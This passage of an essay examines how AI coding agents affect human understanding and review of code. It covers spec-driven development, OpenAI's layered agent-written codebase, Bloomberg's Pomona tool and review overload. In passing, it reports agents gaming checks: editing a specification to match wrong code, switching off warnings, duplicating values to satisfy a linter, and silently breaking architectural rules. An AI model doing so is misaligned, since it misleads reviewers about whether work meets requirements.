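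The study also found that 81.5% of specifications had one recorded commit. This doesn't show that people abandon the documents after writing them, because the histories the researchers retrieved stop when a file is moved or renamed, and OpenSpec moves every completed change to its archive. Archived changes are also records of finished work, which nobody is supposed to revise.

OpenSpec's lasting specifications are a fairer test of upkeep. Of these, 47% had one commit and 30% had three or more. Commit counts are still an imperfect measure, because a file with one commit may describe a feature that never changed, and a file with several may have had only its spelling corrected.

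The most important finding for anyone trying to understand a system later is Agarwal and colleagues' observation that most archived change records are agents' descriptions of what changed, not why. They give no percentage for this in their discussion, and the AI judge read each specification on its own, so it would have missed reasons given in a design file next to it. Still, none of the interviewees described a tool that presents alternative designs or records the rejected ones. A newcomer who reads "set maximum wait to 47 seconds" in a change record gets an accurate description, but learns no more than the code already shows about why that limit was chosen.

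### Drift and decay

A specification and its code can diverge in two ways. Agarwal and colleagues use the term implementation drift for an agent's departure from the specification while it writes the code. For example, the specification might require a login session to expire after 30 minutes, but the agent writes code that ends it after 60. In specification decay, the code matches the specification at first but is changed later, as when the agent correctly implements 30 minutes, the team later decides on 60, and somebody updates the code but not the document.

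Drift happens even with elaborate documents. Böckeler used Spec Kit to add a feature to an existing application, and the agent first made notes on the classes already there. It then treated those notes as new requirements and wrote the classes a second time. She also saw an agent go too far in following one of the team's principles.

Specifications often start to go out of date when someone makes a change that seems too small for the full process. Most people in the study used specifications selectively, and an estimated 82% of the specifications in the repositories described new features. Interviewees commonly fixed bugs by instructing the agent directly, and one said there was no time for the full process during an urgent repair. These fixes alter behaviour that an older specification describes, and a small change may affect ten other features.

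In the session example, an automated comparison would find the same mismatch in both cases, 30 in one place and 60 in the other, so somebody still has to know which number the team wants. The comparison can also be unreliable, because an agent has to interpret ordinary language. One tool maker reported that his checking command worked about half the time. OpenSpec can check the code against a change on request, but Agarwal and colleagues could not establish whether any of the tools checks for agreement after the work is complete.

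*The Spec Growth Engine* proposes a gate that blocks a change when the specification and the code disagree. This would at least make decay hard to ignore. But just as an agent can switch off a complexity warning, it could pass the gate by editing the specification to match its code, which would make the mistaken 60 minutes the official requirement.

Comparing the specification, code and test won't reveal that the agent misunderstood the request from the start. If it wrote the same wrong value, such as 60, in all three, they agree and everything passes. A person who reads the specification can catch the mistake. Handing that review to another agent removes the one point at which a person decides what the system should do.

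### What the documents cost

The best-known figures on the time and tokens needed for specification-first work come from one team's Reddit post, which Agarwal and colleagues quote. The team found that it took about twice as long as giving direct instructions and typically used two to three times as many tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. The team also "couldn't prove it improved the code".

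Measured token use and costs vary a lot with the task and the model. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents that first extracted a specification and then wrote tests from it used 38% more tokens than agents that wrote tests directly, and their tests covered more of the code. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), researchers told an agent to research, plan, implement and verify its work on 80 tasks. With the model set to low reasoning effort, costs rose by 56% and the agent solved no more tasks. At high effort, costs fell by 7% and it solved three more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) also found that a careful description could save a substantial number of tokens on some tasks.

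None of these figures includes the time people spend reading. Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her many repetitive files, when she would rather have reviewed code. She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to produce and review them. An engineer who rebuilt part of a hobby application for Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) had a similar experience, with "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits for the agent.

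Agarwal and colleagues found more varied opinions. Several tool users complained that long specifications written by agents were tiring to read. Some tool makers reported less mental effort because they reviewed a concise specification instead of the code. That saves effort only if the specification is short and the code follows it.

### Whether the document helps

Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (April 2026) described two camps of practitioners, one relying on ever better agents with minimal structure and the other favouring defined workflows and detailed specifications. Of the 21 people in the interviews, 18 said specifications made agents more reliable. But models were improving over the same period, and the interviewees couldn't separate the two effects.

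Hill (2026) tested the industry's claims about defects on 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified specification-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the pull request's description. These criteria are loose, since a developer can link an issue or write a tidy description after finishing the code. The study therefore can't establish whether writing a specification first helps.

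Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, most of them taken from an international standard for requirements. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of all commits in the best-scoring third of projects and 20.4% in the worst-scoring third. But the typical project had about 12 contributors in the top third and three in the bottom third, so the two groups probably differed in many other ways. Results for bug density in the code were mixed. The researchers treat the association as a hypothesis for others to test.

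InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports a small controlled comparison in which five experienced reviewers each examined two banking services written by AI. Each reviewer had the approved specification and design for one service, and only a list of functions for the other. The services contained 11 and 10 real departures from the specification.

| Average result | With specification | Code only |
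|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a specific requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Review time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The specification nearly doubled the review time and didn't help people find more faults. The 0% was unavoidable, since reviewers without a specification had no requirements to cite. Their repeated comments that they couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended are more interesting. The unexplained 47 seconds presented the same difficulty, which the specification resolved.

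Five people are too few to rule out a modest effect on the number of faults. The choice of a bank may also have mattered, because most programmers know that a transfer shouldn't create money and so can guess many of the rules. I expect a specification to help more with rules that nobody could guess, but the experiment didn't test that.

The article also describes an experiment in which two strong AI models wrote code for simple tasks. They succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote the code straight away, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about awkward cases first without writing a specification. The improvement on these tasks seems to have come from the reasoning rather than from the written specification.

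Agarwal and colleagues suggest something similar about people. The benefit of a specification over chat instructions may come mostly from developers working out what they want before they delegate the task. Nine of the 21 interviewees described such an effect. Some found that writing a specification clarified their goals, and others discovered what they hadn't decided when they read the agent's draft. One asks "is that what I want?" when reading each draft.

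If this explanation is right, the planning modes built into ordinary coding agents should work about as well, and a specification that nobody reads closely should do little good. *AfterVibe* (2026) would make a useful contrast because it recovers specifications from chat sessions after the work is done, which produces the document without the forethought. Agarwal and colleagues propose a direct test in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and a third group writes none. They do not report running this test, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

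Specifications can also help people who didn't write them. The reviewers in the banking experiment learned from the specification which behaviour was intended. In a few organisations, developers and colleagues in other roles exchanged specifications, and people there reported a better shared understanding. A product owner told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing". The benefit was modest in developer-only teams.

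The author of a specification can gain understanding just by writing it or correcting a draft. Everyone else depends on the document, which in most of these repositories has one author, shows few signs of review and often gives no reasons. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria themselves, record the reasons for important decisions, and keep temporary implementation details separate from the requirements they want to maintain. Most interviewees who set the acceptance criteria or checked the agent's tests didn't describe verification as a problem, though nobody measured whether fewer defects got past them.

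## Strict module boundaries in OpenAI's million-line codebase

People can learn from a specification what the payment retries should do, but to change the retries they still have to find out which other code relies on them. In a large codebase, that search can take longer than the change. Programmers shorten the search by dividing a system into modules, parts that each have a defined job. Other code should use a module only through its interface, the functions it offers and what each one takes and returns.

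How much this helps depends on where the module boundaries are. Parnas (1972) argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that designers should start from the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and have each module hide one of them from the rest. Programmers call this information hiding. If one module hides how the system retries payments, programmers working on other code only need to know that `charge(order)` returns an answer. The team can then change the 47-second maximum without anyone rereading the code for the order page.

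Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program that takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line ("the cat sat", "cat sat the", "sat the cat") and sorts the results. The conventional design had a module for each step, such as reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules shared the same tables in memory, so changing how the program stored characters meant changing every module. In the alternative, one module stored the lines and the others called it to get characters, so the same change affected only that module.

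The first design was also harder to understand, because the tables used for printing only made sense to someone who knew how the earlier steps had built them. Parnas called this a subjective judgement and didn't test it on readers. He also warned that, unless a tool merged the modules' code when building the program, the second design could run much more slowly because its modules would constantly call one another.

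A strict structure can reduce the number of possible dependencies between modules. One module depends on another when it uses the other's code. If each of 10 modules may use any of the other nine, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible dependencies. If the modules have a fixed order and each may use only earlier ones, there are 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45. If each may use only the module directly before it, there are 9.

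A fixed order also prevents loops. If A uses B, B uses C and C uses A, nobody can fully understand one without the other two. It means, too, that someone who changes the eighth of ten modules has to check only the ninth and tenth for code that uses it.

### A million lines from an empty repository

An OpenAI team used strict module boundaries in a codebase written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including tooling and documentation, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex even wrote the first version of its own instructions. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

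An engineer describes a task, and the agent writes the change, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they approve. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. The volume of code makes this hard to avoid. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading a million lines once would take 2,000 hours, or about three-quarters of the hours three full-time engineers work in five months.

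The team estimates that building the product by hand would have taken ten times as long, but nobody built a version by hand for comparison. Böckeler notes in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also notes that the post doesn't explain how the team verifies what the software does, since the measures it describes mostly concern internal quality. Lopopolo does describe agents that operate the application in a browser and record videos of a bug before and after the fix, but he gives no defect rates, so an outsider can't tell how well this works.

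Progress was slow at first. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what tool, document or rule it lacked, and had Codex add it. Lopopolo says teams usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

### Tracing a forbidden dependency

Each business domain, such as the application's settings, has the same six layers. Lopopolo names the layers but doesn't define them, so the table lists what they usually contain, with examples from the payment system.

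| Layer | Usual contents | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Definitions of data | What a payment record contains |
| Config | Settings | The 47-second maximum |
| Repo | Reading and writing stored data | Saving a failed payment |
| Service | Business rules | Deciding when to try again |
| Runtime | Starting and running the services | Running retries that are due |
| UI | What the user sees | The order page |

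Code may depend on other layers in only one direction, which Lopopolo calls "forward". This presumably means that later layers may use earlier ones, since a data definition doesn't need a screen. Features that every domain needs, such as login, come in through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters and tests of the code's structure block all other dependencies.

Suppose an agent has to save the time of the next payment attempt. It edits a file in the Repo layer and imports `retry_delay`, which is in Service. (This example is invented, since the post doesn't show a violation.)

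```python
# payments/repo/orders.py
from payments.service.retry import retry_delay

def save_failure(order, attempt):
    order.next_try = now() + retry_delay(attempt)
    store(order)
```

The linter can tell each file's layer from its folder. It finds that a Repo file imports a Service file, which comes later in the order, and reports an error:

```text
payments/repo/orders.py imports payments/service/retry.py.
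Repo may use only Types and Config.
Fix: calculate the time in Service and pass it to Repo.
```

The last line matters most to an agent. OpenAI's engineers write these messages to include repair instructions. The agent can then remove the import and have Service pass in the finished time:

```python
def save_failure(order, next_try):
    order.next_try = next_try
    store(order)
```

A person can now understand how the system saves a failed payment without knowing anything about the retry rules. But the agent could also have satisfied the linter by copying `min(2 ** attempt, 47)` into the Repo file. That would avoid the forbidden import but leave the 47 in two files, and someone who changed it in one could easily miss the other.

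Parnas argued in 1972 that a strict order among modules and a division that hides design decisions are both desirable, but that a system can have either one without the other. OpenAI's layer rule enforces only the order. A separate rule favours shared packages over helpers written from scratch, and background agents look for violations, but this works only if an agent recognises that a helper duplicates existing code.

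*ContextCov* (2026) similarly separates rules that a program can check from rules that require judgement. It describes a tool that builds a graph of a project's dependencies and reports any that cross a forbidden boundary. For rules about what a piece of code is meant to do, the tool uses an AI model and issues only a warning.

Telling an agent to respect a boundary is less reliable than checking that it did. In *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation in Large Language Model* (2025), researchers told models to keep business logic separate from the database, then gave them a reason to break that rule by asking for better performance. A small Llama 3 model broke it in four of five runs, Claude 4.5 in one and GPT-5.1 in none. Five runs per model are too few to rank them, and newer models may do better.

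### The map, the documents and the Friday clean-ups

The team first put all its guidance in one large `AGENTS.md`, a file that Codex loads at the start of every session. The file left less room in Codex's context for the task and the code, quickly went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications, plans with decision logs, and a file that grades the quality of each domain and layer.

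Linters check that the documents are up to date, correctly structured and linked to one another. A recurring agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. The team has largely left this agent to decide whether a description is still true, which takes judgement that a linter can't provide.

Context files such as `AGENTS.md` seem to describe file locations more accurately than dependencies. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked these files against the code in 3,346 open-source projects. About 98% of the statements about file and folder locations were right. But 33 of the 184 rules about which code may import what were false when written, and nearly all of these stayed false. One file banned a Go library from business code that already imported it in 107 places.

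Most of the violations were older than the project's first context file, so the developers had apparently described the architecture they wanted rather than the one they had. New violations were rare, with 14 confirmed in 7,480 later commits. Commits with signs of agent help broke the rules more often than others (0.29% against 0.16%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A false rule can mislead an agent. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard that contradicted working code. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it led to worse code. A new employee who found the banned library in 107 places would probably ask about it. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* concludes that an outdated file of conventions can be worse than having none.

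OpenAI's team avoided much of this problem by starting with an empty repository and enforcing the rules with linters. A team with an older codebase has to add such checks later, which Böckeler compares to running a code analyser for the first time and "drowning in alerts". She suspects that this may not be worth the effort for some old applications.

The linters also limit file length, though Lopopolo doesn't give the limit. An agent can comply by cutting a file in the middle, as it can with an overly complex function. A good split might still help the next agent. In a small experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, irrelevant material did harm when it was inside files the agents had to read, but not when it was in separate documents they could skip. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

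Even with these rules, the code got messier, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They couldn't keep up, so they wrote "golden principles" and had background agents search for code that violated them. These agents update the quality grades and open small pull requests with fixes. A person can review most of these pull requests in less than a minute, and they then merge automatically.

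This freed a fifth of the engineers' week, but the Friday clean-ups had also given them a regular reason to read the code. A person who approves a repair in under a minute probably learns little about the code around it. Lopopolo doesn't report how the change affected the engineers' knowledge of the system.

### Legible to Codex or to people

Lopopolo says the team optimises the repository "first for Codex's legibility", so that an agent can work out the whole business domain from the files alone. He accepts that the code won't always suit people's taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agent runs.

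Much of what helps an agent also helps people. A decision that exists only in a Slack thread or in somebody's head is invisible to both Codex and an engineer who joins three months later, so recording it in the repository helps both. A short map and a predictable set of layers should also help anyone new to the code. Böckeler sees the same overlap in programming tools, where what is good for humans keeps turning out to be good for AI.

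A study of single files provides some evidence for this overlap. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, had AI models restructure 5,000 Python files from programming competitions. The models were more likely to preserve a program's behaviour if the file scored high on CodeHealth, a metric that CodeScene calibrated for human comprehension. Competition programs are short, though, and the study didn't test the boundaries between modules.

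Trivedi and Schmitt came closer to testing these boundaries when they compared Claude Code on clean and messy versions of the same projects. On tasks involving several modules, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens in the clean versions and returned to files it had already edited about half as often. On tasks centred on one dense piece of code, it read slightly more tokens and opened 11% more files in the clean versions, because the clean-up had spread the logic over more functions.

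Two of the tasks show why the result can go either way. In one project, the clean-up replaced two methods of several hundred lines with short ones that passed each case to a named function, so the agent could search for the right name, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the clean-up left the main logic alone and added functions around it, and the agent read 8% more. People would probably notice the same difference. But both versions of each project had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show what stricter module boundaries would do.

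Agents and people have different memory needs. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents used a fact just as reliably when it was at the far end of a 128,000-character text as when it was next to the code they were editing. That is about 3,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line, and few people would remember a detail from that far back. A codebase could therefore give an agent everything it needs while leaving related facts too scattered for a person to connect. People also carry what they learn from one week to the next, while Codex depends on what is in the repository, so frequent restructuring could make a person's knowledge out of date but have little effect on an agent.

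Replacing parts of outside libraries may also make the code easier for Codex to use but harder for people to understand. The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public library, such as a helper that limits how many tasks run at once, because the library's behaviour was hard for the agent to work with. Codex can inspect and change all of the rewritten code, and tests cover every line. But a new engineer may already know the public library, and will have to learn OpenAI's version from scratch.

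Agents and people may differ most in how they handle the codebase's size. An agent can search a million lines for every use of a function in seconds. A person can run the same search but still has to understand the results. The layers reduce how much anyone has to read for a single change, but they don't give anyone an overall understanding of the product. OpenAI could test whether its engineers have that understanding by asking them to predict which domains a proposed change would affect, then comparing their answers with what happened. Lopopolo doesn't describe such a test.

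### Working from part of the codebase

The case for strict boundaries is based on the assumption that an agent sees only part of a large codebase and so misses things elsewhere in it. Review comments are one way to test this, because a reviewer may point out an existing function that the agent overlooked. One such comment read in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file that the agent's pull request hadn't touched.

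Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched for review comments that named existing code outside the change, using a program that matched names in the text to files and functions in the repository. Among 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named such code. The odds rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. If the share were 5% in one repository, the expected share in a repository with ten times as many code files would be about 6.6%.

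Farrag found almost the same rise for pull requests without signs of AI use, so this may not be evidence that agents lose track of large codebases. In the main comparison, the rise was slightly steeper for agents, but just within the range Farrag had set in advance as negligible. The difference disappeared in some other analyses, including one that compared pull requests from the same repository and month. A simpler explanation is that large repositories contain more existing code for reviewers to mention, whoever wrote the change.

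The study doesn't show that agents are blameless either. Farrag's program found fewer than half of the references it should have found. Of the comments on agents' work, 53% were on pull requests opened from a developer's own account, and that developer may have given the agent information it couldn't see. The rise was concentrated in repositories with up to about 3,000 code files, and the estimates for larger ones were imprecise. At 300 lines a file, OpenAI's codebase would have about 3,300 files.

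Farrag also found no clear sign that a context file changed the pattern. Most of the comments that pointed to code outside the change named a particular function or class, and a 100-line map can't list every function and class in a million lines of code. People supplied this information in the open-source projects, but agents do most of the reviewing at OpenAI, and a reviewing agent may also have seen only part of the codebase.

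Controlled experiments give firmer evidence that missing information matters. Mohammadi and colleagues invented four software libraries and asked models to convert programs from each library's old version to its new one. Without the conversion rules, no model completed a task in 154 trials. When the prompt contained the rules and the source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. Agents that lacked a fact usually guessed instead of stopping, though some models reported that they were stuck. Module boundaries can reduce the number of facts an agent needs to make a change, but the agent still has to get the facts it does need.

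### Experiments with structure

Strict boundaries can make tasks harder for agents. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, *Constraint Decay*, in which adding architectural rules to a fixed specification lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points. That is a large loss of working software for the sake of legibility.

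Canedo's own experiment shows how such a rule can make a feature harder to build. Six models built a small task manager in which no service could call another directly. When someone commented on a task, the system had to notify the person assigned to it. But the comment service had no record of who that was, and the rule barred it from calling the task service to find out. Some agents found awkward workarounds, and some silently broke the rule. The best solutions had the router, which receives requests, look up the person and pass the name along.

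In the experiment, Canedo described the architecture in different ways, from plain prose to typed interface definitions. Average scores for the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, varied by only 0.17 points on a 10-point scale across these descriptions, while those for one weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied by 2.42. An AI model gave these scores, and each combination of model and description had only three runs. If the pattern holds, teams with strong models can choose whichever description people find easiest to read.

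Automatic checks may recover part of the loss. Canedo cites another experiment, CodeSpec, in which agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when programs checked their code against the architecture and reported problems, compared with 43.8% when the agents had only a written description. OpenAI's linters work on the same principle. But the tasks differed from those in *Constraint Decay*, so the gain can't be compared with the 30-point loss.

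Boundaries can also leave gaps if nobody is responsible for what passes between modules. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a main agent that wrote the core of a program and gave each of nine standard libraries to a separate agent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. Some tests failed as a result, and an agent working alone passed them. In small trials, Mohammadi and colleagues similarly found that dividing a task among agents did harm when the parts depended closely on one another, but not when they were independent.

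All of these experiments measured agents. None had people work with the same system under both strict and loose boundaries, so none could show that strict boundaries help human readers. The main reasons to think they do are still Parnas's argument and long experience with code that people wrote.

### Whether the structure lasts

Lopopolo says that the approach has worked well so far, but that nobody at OpenAI knows how "architectural coherence evolves over years" when agents write everything. Five months is a short time for a large system, and the people who chose the architecture are still there to explain it. Naur's compiler lost its structure over about ten years, after its original programmers stopped advising on it.

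Pan, Zhang and colleagues studied the first steps of this process in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026). They gave agents sequences of three changes to make to real Python projects. The agents attempted each later change twice, once on top of the original developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when building on their own changes. When the tests for all the earlier changes also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points.

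Most of the trouble came from faults the agents had already introduced. Two-thirds of the versions they inherited from their own earlier work failed tests for earlier changes. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task had not already been done, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code.

OpenAI's team has few checks that can block a merge, and it often reruns intermittently failing tests later because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That may be true when agents repair faults within a day. But if a failure that looks intermittent is a real fault, the next agent builds on it, which is when Pan and colleagues found that the harm arises.

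The experiment provides little evidence about a million-line system. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and three changes are far fewer than 1,500. It also tested only whether later agents could continue the work, which they could do for years while fewer and fewer people could explain how the codebase works.

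## Limits on the size of a change at Bloomberg

Module boundaries can reduce how much code a person has to read to understand a change, but they don't limit the size of the change. An agent can rewrite a whole module overnight and submit it as one pull request of several thousand lines. Many teams therefore ask for small diffs. At Bloomberg, the financial data company, one team uses an agent instructed to prioritize small diffs.

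### Why large diffs get worse reviews

A reviewer with half an hour for a pull request can spend 45 seconds on each line if it changes 40 lines, but only about two seconds if it changes 800. Two seconds is enough to notice a misspelled name but not to work out what happens when a bank fails to reply.

A larger diff also contains more combinations of edits, and some faults arise only from a combination. An agent might add a retry to the payment code in one file and, in another file, stop sending the order number that lets the bank recognise a repeated charge. Either edit might be harmless alone, but together they can charge a customer twice. Four changed functions form six pairs that could interact, and 40 form 780. Reviewers don't check all 780, so they have to guess which ones matter.

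The earliest studies of code review looked at a much slower process. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Fagan introduced formal inspections in 1976. A moderator led a meeting with the designer, the programmer and a tester, all of whom had prepared beforehand. The code could not move on until someone had verified every correction. Fagan reported that in some cases inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing.

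In the early 1990s, Votta questioned whether inspection meetings were necessary. He found that people discovered most faults while preparing alone. In another experiment, inspections with and without meetings did not differ significantly in the number of faults detected. Open-source developers, who lived too far apart to meet, were already reviewing one another's work by email. Those on the Apache web server did frequent reviews of small changes.

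This research links finding faults to one person reading carefully, and people read less carefully when a diff is long. It doesn't establish how long a diff can get before reviews start to fail.

The best recent evidence on agents' pull requests concerns the effort of reviewing them. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests from 2,807 open-source projects and measured effort by counting reviews and comments. Size was the dominant factor, with a correlation of about 0.6. The researchers also tested how well size alone identified the most demanding fifth of pull requests. When they compared a pull request from that fifth with one from the rest, size alone identified the more demanding one 93% of the time for later pull requests, but only 65% of the time in unfamiliar projects (guessing would achieve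 50%). Adding details such as file types raised the 65% to 83%. A size limit that suits one project may therefore suit another badly.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of faults found. A long diff gets more comments partly because it has more lines to comment on. The 28% of pull requests that merged within a minute of submission had a median of 68 changed lines. Hardly anyone can review 68 lines in a minute, so a low effort score for these pull requests probably means that nobody reviewed them.

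### A backlog ranked by ease of review

*Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes Bloomberg's tool of the same name, which looks for small improvements to existing code and submits them one at a time. The tool consists of three text files: instructions for scanning the code, instructions for repairing it, and a ranked backlog of jobs. The files work with any current coding agent. The first team to adopt them had a Python codebase.

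Scanning starts when the backlog runs out of high-priority jobs. Three agents search the code in parallel:

- The first looks for linter rules and stricter type checks that the team could switch on.
- The second collects old "TODO" notes, comments that contradict the code, and code that never runs.
- The third looks for modules without tests, functions longer than 50 lines and departures from the team's coding standards.

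The main agent then combines their findings, removes duplicates and gives each job a priority:

| | Easy to review | Hard to review |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | P1: do first | P3: worth doing, but plan how to split it |
| Low benefit | P2: quick wins | P4: do not pick |

A job has a high benefit if it catches or prevents bugs, makes maintenance easier or helps developers, for example through clearer error messages. It is easy to review if a tool can do it automatically, if it is repetitive enough to scan quickly, if it affects a single file or rule, or if it doesn't change the program's behaviour. The ranking therefore accounts for the reviewer's time before the agent writes anything.

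In the repair step, the agent takes the first job from the highest category. One entry in the team's backlog was to switch on a linter rule that puts imports, the lines at the top of a file that name the other code it uses, in a standard order. The entry had a separate item for each of several folders. The agent takes the first folder, makes the change, and runs the tests and linters.

The agent was originally instructed to aim for about 10 changed lines and to split anything larger, for instance by changing one folder and putting the others back in the backlog. After making a change, the agent removes the finished job from the backlog, records the reason for the change, and opens a pull request with a title explaining what improved and why it matters. A person must approve every pull request.

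### Thirty-nine pull requests in three months

The team used Pomona from mid-March to mid-June 2026. One member started each run by hand, and the team aimed for one pull request per working day. Pomona produced 39 in 55 working days. The team merged 32 (82%), accepting 28 without further commits and 25 without any comment beyond the required approval.

Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created because someone had started Pomona again before the team had reviewed its previous change. The team rejected two more for their formatting and closed the seventh without giving a reason.

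The median time to close a pull request was 2 hours and 14 minutes. This includes waiting in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. Duplicates that the team closed within minutes also lower the median slightly.

The agent did well, but nobody submitted the same improvements in larger pull requests for comparison, so the study can't show that small diffs caused the high acceptance rate. The tasks were also mostly mechanical. Two-thirds of the pull requests (26 of 39) fixed linter violations, five added tests, three removed dead code, and the rest did jobs specific to the codebase.

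Agents tend to do well on tasks like these anyway. For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh studied 9,428 pull requests by agents in popular Python projects. They found that narrow, well-defined tasks generally had the highest merge rates. Across all tasks, the projects merged 77% of the pull requests, not far below Pomona's 82%.

Williams and colleagues also did not measure how many faults reviewers caught or what reviewers learned about the codebase. The 25 approvals without comment might mean that the changes were obviously right, or that reviewers had stopped looking closely. Even a careful reviewer learns almost nothing about what the system does from a diff that only reorders imports.

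### Why the 10-line instruction failed

Pomona's pull requests were much larger than instructed. They had a median of 37 changed lines and a mean of 58, and ranged from 5 to 168. Nine changed more than 100 lines.

According to Williams and colleagues, the agent sometimes ignored the limit on repetitive work, and the largest diffs typically applied one linter rule to a whole file or folder. The instructions may have contributed, because they set a target of roughly 10 lines but also included a suggestion to split work by folder, and a folder can easily need more than that. If 11 files in a folder each need four changed lines, the total is 44.

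The team then raised the limit to 100 lines and had a program reject any larger pull request, so the agent no longer decides whether an exception is reasonable. The higher limit reflects what reviewers had coped with. They merged more than half of the nine largest pull requests on the day they arrived, although the new limit would have blocked all nine.

A line count is still a crude measure of difficulty. An agent could change the 47-second maximum wait to 60 in one line, but the reviewer would have to find out how the bank treats idle sessions. A change that sorts the imports in 35 files might need only a glance. Williams and colleagues call for better ways to estimate review effort, and Dao and colleagues warn that a size limit can penalise large restructurings that a project needs. They suggest flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines, with exceptions for work linked to a recorded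 issue.

The team's limit of one pull request a day may have mattered as much as the limit on size. At the mean of 58 lines, the 39 pull requests add up to about 2,250 changed lines. A person reading 200 lines an hour could read them in about 11 hours, spread over three months. When Williams and colleagues described the idea to 12 Bloomberg engineers who didn't use Pomona, ten wanted to try it and ten liked the small diffs. But eight of them said they would review only two or three such pull requests a week.

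### A company that doubled its output

The Bloomberg team limited the agent's output to what people could review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor, examined a company that started with a target for output. It followed 802 developers at the unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and developers could use AI tools without a spending limit.

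The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, its total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times the early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
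| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review.

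The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if people can carefully read only a fairly fixed amount and simply approve any extra.

The pull requests got larger, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Even so, the median of 61 lines was well below Bloomberg's new limit of 100. A similar limit would have allowed most of these pull requests, and reviewers would still have had twice as much to review. To protect reviewers' attention, a company also has to limit the number of changes or add reviewers.

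He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and, according to the researchers, outages and code that has become harder to maintain. The study didn't test what the developers understood.

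AI reviewers may not make up for the missing human attention. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

### A million lines in one pull request

Bun's move from the programming language Zig to Rust contrasts sharply with Pomona. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator describes the move in Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

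Sumner had Claude translate all 1,448 Zig files over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies working at once. The resulting pull request added 1,009,272 lines. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* puts the number of files at about 2,188.

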